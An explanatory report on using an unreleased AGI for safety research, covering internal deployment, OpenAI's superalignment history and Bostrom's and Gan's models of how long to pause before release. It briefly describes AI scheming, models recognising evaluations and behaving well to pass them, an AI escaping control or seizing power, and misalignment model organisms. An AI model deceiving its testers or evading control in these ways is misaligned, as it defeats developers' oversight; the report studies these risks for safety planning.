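# Using an AGI for safety research in the period before its release

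## The period between building an AGI and releasing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people can. Several plans for building such a system safely depend on a short period when a company has it and the public does not. During that period, researchers could examine the real system instead of relying only on theory and weaker models. They could test it, try to make it misbehave, and use it for safety research. In this report, "the window" means this period, and "AGI-capable" describes a system with the required ability.

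Most of this research concerns alignment. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, which present training methods do not guarantee. Researchers also use "alignment" to mean the work of making an AI aligned. The hope is that people with the system running on their own computers could use the period before release to quickly learn much of what they could not have learned before it was built.

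### What opens the window and what closes it

This period begins when an AGI-capable system exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes the launch date as T = T_agi + T_pause. T_agi is the time from now until full AGI is technically ready to deploy. T_pause is any further delay that people choose before rolling the system out at scale, which is the length of the period discussed here.

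The start of this period is hard to date because a company could have built an AGI without knowing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that it scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A developer that had tried only the standard software would have underrated its own model.

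The period ends when the AGI is widely deployed, though perhaps gradually. Bostrom allows that a launch may be a long series of small releases and integrations into the economy rather than a single event.

The period before release also ends when the company finishes a stronger model. If researchers are only halfway through their work by then, their findings describe a system the company is no longer about to release. Some of those findings will apply to the new model, but learning which ones takes more work.

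The developer can also lose the system. Someone may steal its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), or the system may escape the company's control. The developer's lead time, meaning how long it could pause before a competitor caught up, also limits how long it can wait.

### What researchers would do with the system

Until an AGI exists, safety researchers do not know which algorithms and architecture it will use. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they have the actual system, and calls this a "safety windfall". Four kinds of work would contribute to it.

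The developer's staff would study the AGI as an object of research. They have the weights, the training data and the versions saved during training, so they can look for the internal computations behind a behaviour and find out when in training it appeared. Outsiders who can reach a model only through a chat window can do little of this.

Before releasing an AGI, its developers would evaluate it by giving it set tasks and recording what it can do and how it behaves. They can use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

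Researchers would deliberately provoke failures in the AGI. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrated the idea with King Lear, who hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him and learns their character only once they have power. A more careful Lear would announce the handover, keep the real power for another week and watch how they behaved. Researchers can run tests like this on an AI many times, because they control everything it receives. Shlegeris conceded that the AI has the advantage in theory, since detecting a fake situation is easier than creating a convincing one. Researchers can also train a model to have a fault like the one they fear, then see whether their methods find and repair it. Such a model is called a misalignment analogy, or a "model organism", after the animals that biologists keep for experiments.

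They would also use the system as an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. If this worked, it would speed up the other three kinds of work too. It also requires giving the system real tasks and real access. A company can extend this use as far as deference, where AIs do nearly all the safety research and make the strategic decisions, while people can check little of it.

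### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

Using an AGI as a researcher is already a kind of deployment. A model passes through three stages on its way to the public. In the research stage, its developer trains and inspects it, and nobody relies on it for practical work. The second stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The third is external deployment, which makes the model available to customers or the public.

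Internal deployment differs from research in that the system is put to practical use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes an internally deployed system as one that performs tasks and produces value, but only inside the company. Such systems often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model may also have permission to read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do.

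"Before deployment" is ambiguous. A company that tested a model before deployment may have tested it before anyone used it for real work, or only before outsiders could buy it, after employees had been using it for months. A company's internal models can be considerably more capable than its public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton compared the two using a chart of Anthropic's models by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The chart dates each internal model by the day most employees could use it. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the capability index he used.

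Lawmakers have not settled the meaning either. Stix and colleagues went through more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than a public release. On the closer reading of Kwon and Casper, the coverage is patchy:

- The EU AI Act appears to reach systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts those developed and deployed solely for scientific research and development, an exemption that a company might try to claim for a system it used only on alignment.
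- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use explicitly, but leave key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined.
- A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally.

The ambiguity matters for safety as well as for law, because the period before wide release includes internal deployment. Stix and colleagues describe the danger of scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly assign its AI research, or even the jobs of its safety researchers, to a scheming system. Withholding the system from the public would not prevent this. Anthropic has made a similar point about its own models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November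 2026 on alarm among staff at both companies. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Brinton would go further and bar companies from using any model that has not been publicly released for their internal research and development. He argues that a hidden lead reduces transparency and intensifies the race between developers. Taken strictly, his rule would let researchers examine and test an unreleased AGI but not use it in their work, which is what the earliest advocates of a period before release cared about most.

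### How the idea developed

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The business term means the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike reasoned that people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, so they should pursue the smaller goal of building an AI that is capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster and can try more things in parallel, and it would not need access to the open internet. People would mostly have to judge its ideas, which Leike thought was easier than coming up with them. The main danger he saw was that a similar system might speed up general AI progress more than alignment research.

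A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to the step in which people judge alignment strategies. If people select the strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, they will also favour strategies that merely look promising. Leike's plan is vulnerable to this problem unless people, perhaps with AI help, can tell sound work from work that is only plausible.

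The proposal had become company strategy by August, when OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of handing almost all the mental labour of alignment research to AI. Leike and his co-authors expected that a fairly narrow system, at human level in the relevant fields, would be enough, and that such a system would be easier to align than a general one. They also warned that the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case the company would get little help from its own systems.

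In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris imagined a company, Magma, that is close to building and deploying an AI powerful enough to transform the world. If Magma doesn't use its AI, another developer's system may cause a catastrophe. If Magma uses its AI for everything it can, that AI may seize power. Magma has many options between these extremes, depending on which tasks it gives the AI and how closely it checks the system. Shlegeris saw it as his job to make one particular period of a year or two go well. Besides doing alignment research, Magma's AI might fix weaknesses in computer security or help detect dangerous projects elsewhere.

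When he published the talk, he regretted its tone. He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10 to 20% if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called that unacceptable. He wrote that the plan was for dire circumstances and that he would feel substantially safer if companies spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a year.

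OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised staff and computing power for Leike's idea. It announced a four-year effort to align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead the team, which would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, the host summed up the plan as building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. To establish that trust, the team planned to develop a scalable training method, check the resulting model's behaviour and internals for problems, and then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught them.

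The team lasted less than a year before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that management routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had defined the 20%, which could have meant an equal portion each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

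Superalignment ended with three of its four years left and most of the promised resources missing, so it was not a fair test of the technical plan. It is better evidence about how a company sets priorities. A company can publicly commit to safety research and still, quarter by quarter, give the chips to something else, and an AGI-capable system would have many more profitable uses than the models of 2024 had. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, answered Leike by promising more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theory for future ones. That is close to the reasoning for doing safety research in the window before release, but they did not commit to waiting.

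Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, later asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* what an AI company should do if it fully believed that AGI was near. He thought the lists of steps others had published were insufficient given the stakes.

Bostrom's model treats the length of the pause between reaching AGI capability and full deployment as a choice. For many settings of the model, the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly. He also thinks the length of the pause may be easier to influence than the arrival date of AGI, since technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or policymakers might deliberately decide how long to hold it back.

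### Whether any system qualifies yet

It is unclear whether any developer has ever been in the period between building an AGI and releasing it. Bostrom declines to define AGI precisely because his argument does not depend on exactly which systems count. That question is harder to avoid when looking for evidence about the period.

After Astra's release, Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted empirical test exists. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

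Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI more narrowly, as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with abilities so uneven that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

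If Brockman is right, this period ended for Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026, though Hassabis's view implies that no such period has occurred yet. Either way, developers already have models stronger than any they sell. The AGI Society recorded that, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and attributed it to a more capable internal model. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, by November employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all.

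Those withheld models provide the closest observed parallel to the period between building an AGI and releasing it, but they may fall short of AGI, which could bias the evidence in either direction. A weaker system is less useful as a researcher, so its results may understate what an AGI could contribute. It may also be worse at hiding its faults, in which case tests that work well on it would make testing an AGI look easier than it is.

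## Why having the real system might speed up safety research

A developer gains from holding back an AGI only if its researchers can learn things about safety in that time that they could not have learned earlier. Bostrom thinks they could, and that they would learn fastest at the start. His reasoning has four premises:

- Some safety questions depend on details of the actual system.
- Nobody can know those details until the system exists.
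- Once it exists, researchers can replace guesses with experiments.
- Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so progress is fast and then slows down.

Bostrom expects only moderate progress in safety research before AGI, while researchers have to rely on theory and weaker systems. Once they have the AGI, they could raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and build oversight into its weights.

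He divides the time after AGI into four periods. In the first, progress is very rapid for perhaps weeks to months. Researchers then run out of the most obvious ideas, but progress stays fast for about a year because they still have the system and its help. For several years after that, they advance at roughly their pre-AGI pace, because having the system only makes up for the harder problems that remain. Finally, progress becomes very slow and consists of fundamental research or developing new architectures.

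Bostrom assumes these lengths, and nobody has measured them. If they are roughly right, a month of delay just after AGI arrives improves safety more than a month at any other time. A pause that comes too early could do harm, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later.

### Which research needs the system

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses safety work that people will have to do just before powerful AGI arrives, or even afterwards, because they could not or did not do it earlier. His simplest example is testing source code for bugs. For every line of an AGI's code, someone can ask what a bug in it would do and write a test for it. One wrong sign might make a line of training code reward a behaviour it should penalise, but nobody can look for that mistake until someone has written the line. Byrnes thinks everyone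 agrees that some safety work of this kind is unavoidable.

People can develop a theory of what "aligned" should mean without studying the AGI. Suppose a user asks an AI for something that the user will later regret. People can work out today whether an aligned system should obey, refuse or try to change the user's mind, and they would not find the answer by reading the AGI's code. The AGI might still help by thinking about the question.

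Much research lies between these examples. In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala argued that a lot of it needs the system, or something close to it. He had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what AGI would look like, and one wrong assumption might make a whole paper meaningless. He also pointed to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave confident answers on subjects it had no information about. Those answers were a mild but concrete example of something like deception, which researchers could not have studied before such models existed.

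A commenter compared most AI experiments to trying a new engine and learning only whether it runs better or worse than expected. To understand the engine, engineers have to open it and measure the temperature, pressure and friction inside. Someone replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that does not exist yet. A third person pointed out that 19th-century engineers built good engines without such sensors, and credited this to thermodynamics, the kind of general theory that AI still lacks. But people had used steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, so the example supports Sotala at least as well.

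If an AGI turns out to be a larger version of existing models, trained in much the same way, researchers can learn many of the relevant details before they have the system itself. They would then have less to discover in the period before release, but their tools would probably work from the first day. If AGI requires a new design, they will have more to discover and fewer working tools to start with. Byrnes doubted in 2023 that researchers already had every important insight needed for AGI, but he thought some of them should plan for the possibility that they did.

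Some experiments remain impossible even with the AGI. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes one in a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. A central safety question is whether an AI behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. The natural test is to run it until it has enough power to take over easily and see whether it does. Researchers can't do that, so they have to rely on indirect tests, and having the AGI gives them better material for those.

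Researchers may also find a fault that they cannot fix before release. Byrnes imagines a team whose code reliably produces deception. They may have no idea how to fix it, or they may think they have fixed it when they have only made the system better at not getting caught. They may also find that the whole approach is wrong and that they have no time to start again with a different design. The discovery would still be valuable if it persuaded the developer not to release the system. But Bostrom puts work on new architectures in the last and slowest of his four periods, so a short pause would be unlikely to produce a replacement.

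### Work that more people cannot speed up

Byrnes argues against leaving most safety research until later. He accepts that later researchers will know more about how AGI works, but he thinks they will be much worse placed in other ways, mainly because they will be short of calendar time. If they do not deploy their AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Their company could hire a hundred times as many people, but the work would not finish a hundred times sooner, because some steps have to wait for others.

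Conceptual research is the clearest case, because each idea may depend on the one before. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of those years among themselves, so 180 people would finish that work in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. There is just enough time if AGI is 26 years away, but if someone brings it forward by two years, the four problems will remain unsolved even if the shared work is complete.

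Soares thinks studying an actual artificial mind would be the easiest work to divide among researchers, since many people could observe it at once. A developer with an AGI could therefore make good use of a large staff. Theory is harder to speed up. In the worst case, he thinks, it may need a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished version of the ideas and are young enough to see the problem differently, as he believes happened in quantum physics.

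Commenters objected that Soares's examples of slow work were all theoretical, while engineers have made rapid progress in wartime by working in parallel. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. Another commenter thought a complete theory might be unnecessary at first, because practical methods good enough for a human-level AI would let people use it to develop methods for the next one. This is close to what Leike proposed in 2022. It would make Soares's 25-year problems less urgent, as long as nobody builds the next system before the methods for it are ready.

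Byrnes gives three more examples of work that takes calendar time:

- Researchers have to persuade other people. They need to refine their arguments, gather evidence and learn how to teach the ideas. Byrnes notes that evolution and plate tectonics seem to have won general acceptance partly because the holdouts died.
- Engineers may have to design, build and debug complicated tools before anyone can use them to study the system.
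- A company that hires very quickly runs out of suitable people and has to take those who know less or need long training.

The need for tools is also a reason to doubt that progress would be fastest at the very start. If researchers spend the first two months building tools, the easy discoveries will come after that. A company could avoid some of this delay by building the tools and training the staff on weaker models before it has an AGI. On hiring, Byrnes likewise argues that teaching people about AI safety now increases the number who can help later.

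His point about persuasion is less convincing. He cites the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins as current examples of people who knew the arguments for AI risk and still rejected them. Their rejection shows slow progress only if the arguments are right, which both men dispute. Also, to delay a release, a company needs agreement only from the people who control it, not from a whole scientific field. Those people may still have strong commercial reasons to disagree.

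Early research can also influence which kind of AGI people build, which is another advantage. Byrnes argues that once one design is nearly finished and widely known, a safer alternative would have great difficulty catching up. Researchers who discover in the period before release that they needed another design will learn this when switching designs is hardest.

### Whether this is a reason to reach AGI sooner

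Byrnes argues that even if the best safety research needs an AGI, that is a bad reason to build one quickly. The period for doing that research will come anyway. Bringing it forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years and then return to work. It would be better for them to work during those years and continue afterwards.

One commenter voted against the post because it misrepresented the people it criticised. Sotala thought that AI progress would be slower if it happened now than if it happened later, when people would have more computing power and a better understanding of the brain, so starting now would make the useful period longer. He had not argued that researchers should simply reach AGI sooner. The commenter doubted that anyone seriously held that cruder view and worried that refuting it would make Byrnes's opponents look stupid.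 Byrnes said he regretted the post's snarky tone. He added a fairer version of the argument, citing Sotala and Shah as examples, and the commenter withdrew the vote.

At least some people do seem to hold the cruder view that it is better to race to stronger AIs and then use them for safety. *AGI in sight* (2023), an essay on the race to build AGI, lists this among the arguments against slowing down that its writers had heard several times. Byrnes also thought a comment on his own post was probably an example.

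The hibernation comparison counts against this cruder view but doesn't refute Sotala's argument, because it assumes that the useful period stays the same length whenever it begins. In a made-up example from a commenter on Sotala's post, researchers could have either ten years with the right kind of system available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. Someone could prefer the six years without thinking that earlier research is worthless.

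Byrnes doubts that starting early would make later progress more gradual. To know that it would, someone would have to predict which obstacles will hold up AGI, and in what order. He thinks the world already has more than enough computing power for AGI and lacks only the right algorithms, so starting now would not spread the change over more years. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares gave another reason for doubt in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if computing power and AI grow together, intelligence may have thresholds past which its effects increase very quickly, as they did between chimpanzees and humans.

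Another of Byrnes's commenters suggested that if AI began to automate research sooner, careful developers might make up a larger share of the leading companies. In early 2023, perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, was largely focused on safety. If automation had begun then, about a third of the automated research might have gone to safety. If five less careful companies caught up before it began, the share might fall to an eighth. The commenter admitted that this depended on several assumptions, including that AIs weaker than AGI could do useful alignment research.

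Bostrom also favours speed before AGI in some cases, but for a reason missing from Byrnes's comparison. He counts the people who die of disease and old age during the wait. If safety research will go faster once the AGI exists, and more people die with each year of waiting, it can be better to wait less before AGI and more after. This reason doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the quality of the safety research.

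### What fast AI researchers would change

Byrnes's objection about calendar time is mostly about the limits of human researchers. If an AGI can do good research, a company can run many copies of it, which would relieve the shortage of trained staff. The copies could also write tools much faster than human programmers. They might even shorten work that can't be divided, by thinking faster than a person. At ten times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year problems would take two and a half years. To solve it in six months, an AI would have to think 50 times as fast as a person and never have to wait for an experiment.

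An AGI doing safety research would often have to wait for large models to train, because thinking faster does not make the chips run faster. Suppose a project needs four weeks of thinking and programming, four weeks of training and two weeks for people to study the results. If AIs do the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten. They could save more time by choosing better experiments or finding more efficient ways to train, but fixing a fault that needs a new design would still require a new training run.

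People also need time to understand the results. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. He would like to hire people more competent than himself, but he might choose someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks such risks are more severe with AI. A company can reduce the danger by having people check the AI's work, but then their reading speed limits the pace. If it skips the checks, it is relying on the system whose trustworthiness it wanted to establish.

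The hardest step to speed up may be getting executives, governments and rival companies to agree on whether the evidence justifies further delay. They might reasonably hesitate to accept an AI's own account of whether it is safe. Rivals with similar systems would also be moving faster, which could leave less time for safety research. A developer could save some time by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release, since that decision does not require an AGI.

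## How long the pause should last

Each extra month between building an AGI and releasing it gives researchers more time to make it safe. It also delays the good the system might do, such as curing diseases, and people die while they wait. If a developer knew how fast research was reducing the danger and how much harm each month of waiting caused, it could calculate the best release date. Nobody knows either number well, but the calculation shows which facts matter most.

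### A simplified example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers, not Bostrom's model. Suppose that releasing an AGI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Research can lower that risk, but never below 5%. After t years of waiting, the risk is:

r(t) = r1 + (r0 − r1)e^(−kt)

Here r0 is 20%, r1 is 5%, and k is the speed of safety research. Meanwhile a share m of the people now alive, 1%, die each year from other causes. If a successful release would save everyone still living, the developer should choose the t that maximises (1 − r(t))e^(−mt), the share of today's people who can expect to survive. The best wait is:

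t* = (1/k) ln[(r0 − r1)(k + m) / (m(1 − r1))]

If the result is negative, the developer should release at once.

| Speed k (per year) | Time to halve the removable risk | Best wait | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | none | 20% |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 6.2 years | 11% |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.7 years | 5.5% |
| 12 | 3 weeks | 5 months | 5.1% |

As research gets faster, the best length for the pause first increases and then decreases. At k = 0.05, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, but deaths during that year would amount to about 0.8 points, so the pause isn't worthwhile. At k = 0.15, the first year lowers the risk by about 2 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for six years. At k = 12, researchers remove nearly all the risk they can within five months, after which the developer has little reason to wait.

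A short pause can therefore be best either because research works very well or because it hardly works. The people exposed to the release would face a 5% risk in the first case and a 20% risk in the second.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom does this calculation in more detail. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which means he counts benefits and harms only to people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

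He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He supposes that if the launch went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

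The next version allows people to wait while safety improves. The risk of launching today is p0, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is P(t) = p0e^(−rt). The yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The average number of years a person can expect is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t)(1 − P(t))/m1

The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. E(t) is largest at:

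t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The formula gives these waits for several starting risks and speeds of progress. The percentages along the top are relative, so a 10% yearly reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45%.

| Risk of launching now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
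| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow, though not so slow that waiting achieves nothing.

He then adds three complications. Their effect is easiest to see on a single case, the 9.4-year wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

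- People may care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose much of their value, and the best wait rises to 11.3 years.
- Life may be better after the launch as well as longer. If each year is worth twice as much as a year now, the wait falls to 6.7 years.
- Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a typical allowance for such caution, the wait rises to about 8.4 years.

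None of these changes turns a wait of years into one of months or of many decades.

### Why a brief pause often comes out best

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then adds his four periods after AGI, in which progress starts fast and slows down. In his scenarios, research reduces the remaining risk by 70% a year in the first period of the pause, 25% in the second, 5 or 10% in the third, and 2% from then on.

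For each rate of safety progress, there is a level of risk below which further waiting does more harm than good. With the 3% discount and the doubled quality of life, but without the allowance for caution, that level is about 3% in the first period and 12% in the second. It rises to 37% in the third period, if progress there is 5% a year, and to 53% in the last. A developer facing a 30% risk should therefore keep working through the second period and launch when the third begins. The risk will be no lower than it was the day before, but progress will have become too slow to justify waiting longer.

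The lengths of the periods also matter. If the first lasts three months and the second a year, the same equations give these pauses:

- With a starting risk of 5%, the developer waits three months and launches at just under 4%.
- With a starting risk of 20%, it waits 13 months and launches at 12%.
- With a starting risk of 50%, it waits 15 months and launches at 28%.
- With a starting risk of 80%, it waits a little under five years and launches at 37%.

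Bostrom's own results for this version include the allowance for caution, which makes the pauses somewhat longer. He reports that the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying would be best in many of Bostrom's scenarios. In one example, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before release.

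### Deaths during the pause

If fewer people died during the wait, a longer pause would be worthwhile. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI is ready, before anyone deploys it. For the 20% starting risk above, the pause grows only from 13 months to 15, because progress still slows after the second period and people who discount the future still want the benefits soon. The change is larger when the starting risk is high or people discount the future less.

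An expected fall in the death rate can also justify a longer pause, even before the fall happens. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to launch the AGI 50 years from now, since most people could expect to live that long. They would get 50 years of safety research, with a lower risk of dying during the wait than they would face in ten years at today's death rates.

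He thinks that if the death rate changes suddenly around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall. New drugs need long trials, while AI systems slightly weaker than AGI could quickly help people make biological weapons or start a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be modestly shorter.

The best date also differs from person to person. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. He notes that policies which give extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

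### Letting test results set the date

A developer does not have to choose the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is when the pause begins. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals its actual risk at that moment.

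On average, the risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes or rises to about 64% if it fails. After each test, the developer decides whether to launch or continue the pause. The developer therefore launches early if the system keeps passing and delays for a long time if it keeps failing, which wouldn't be possible with a fixed launch date.

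The gain in the model is small, partly because the tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The assumption about failure is also optimistic, since a very dangerous AI could recognise the test and behave well just to pass it. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

### How a pause can do harm

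The equations assume that everyone stops when they should, does useful safety work and starts again on time. Bostrom warns that real pauses may go differently:

- Development may continue elsewhere, under less careful people or in less cooperative countries. If a pause exempts national security, it may also move into military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving while the most advanced systems stand still. When the pause ends, AI could then advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump.
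- Governments may write rules that create paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- A government strong enough to enforce a pause may use that power for other purposes.
- A temporary pause may never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide "not today".

He gives no probabilities for these outcomes and leaves them out of the equations, so the lengths he calculates are the best ones for a well-run pause.

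Some kinds of pause avoid more of these problems than others. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A government ban could last longer, but it would be more likely to outlast its usefulness. That risk would be greater with an international ban, since development could not continue anywhere.

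### Pausing early or late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares pauses that begin at different times. Gan, an economist, models the period from when an AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI during it. Both numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as judgements, not estimates.

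The 75% is the chance of losing control at any point during the 18 months, whereas Bostrom's risk is the chance that everyone dies because of a single launch. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months are over.

In this model, the danger comes partly from running the current system and partly from moving to a stronger one. A pause in development removes only the second danger. Each month of safety research at the usual level of effort, 5% of computing power, reduces all later danger by 8.3%. Gan chose that figure so that a 12-month pause at the start, with the same level of effort, would lower the probability from 75% to 40%.

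If the company also gives safety researchers the half of its computing power that it normally uses to make AI more capable, they learn about 2.2 times as fast, and the same 12-month pause lowers the probability further, to 15%. In a variant that starts six weeks later and lets development catch up faster afterwards, the probability is 20%. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the forecasting group's judgements, so these results show what follows from those judgements and are not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

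An early pause usually works best in Gan's scenario. At the start, the current system is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead, so whatever researchers learn protects against nearly all of it. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. By about month 16, pausing does more harm than good, because the company would run a very dangerous system for longer, with little danger left to prevent.

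A late pause is clearly better only if two things are true:

- Safety research becomes more productive as the systems get stronger.
- Much of what researchers learn on weaker systems stops being useful for stronger ones.

Gan tests a case in which productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start the pause is just after month 9, which lowers the probability to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning. If productivity triples but early knowledge keeps its value, pausing immediately is still best. If knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, a two-month delay helps negligibly.

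Gan's results challenge Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards. For that advice to hold, the benefit of having the real system may have to be much more than threefold, or early research may have to lose much of its value. But Gan assumes that researchers learn at a constant speed throughout a pause, while Bostrom expects a short burst of rapid learning. If Bostrom is right, a late pause would look better than it does in Gan's results.

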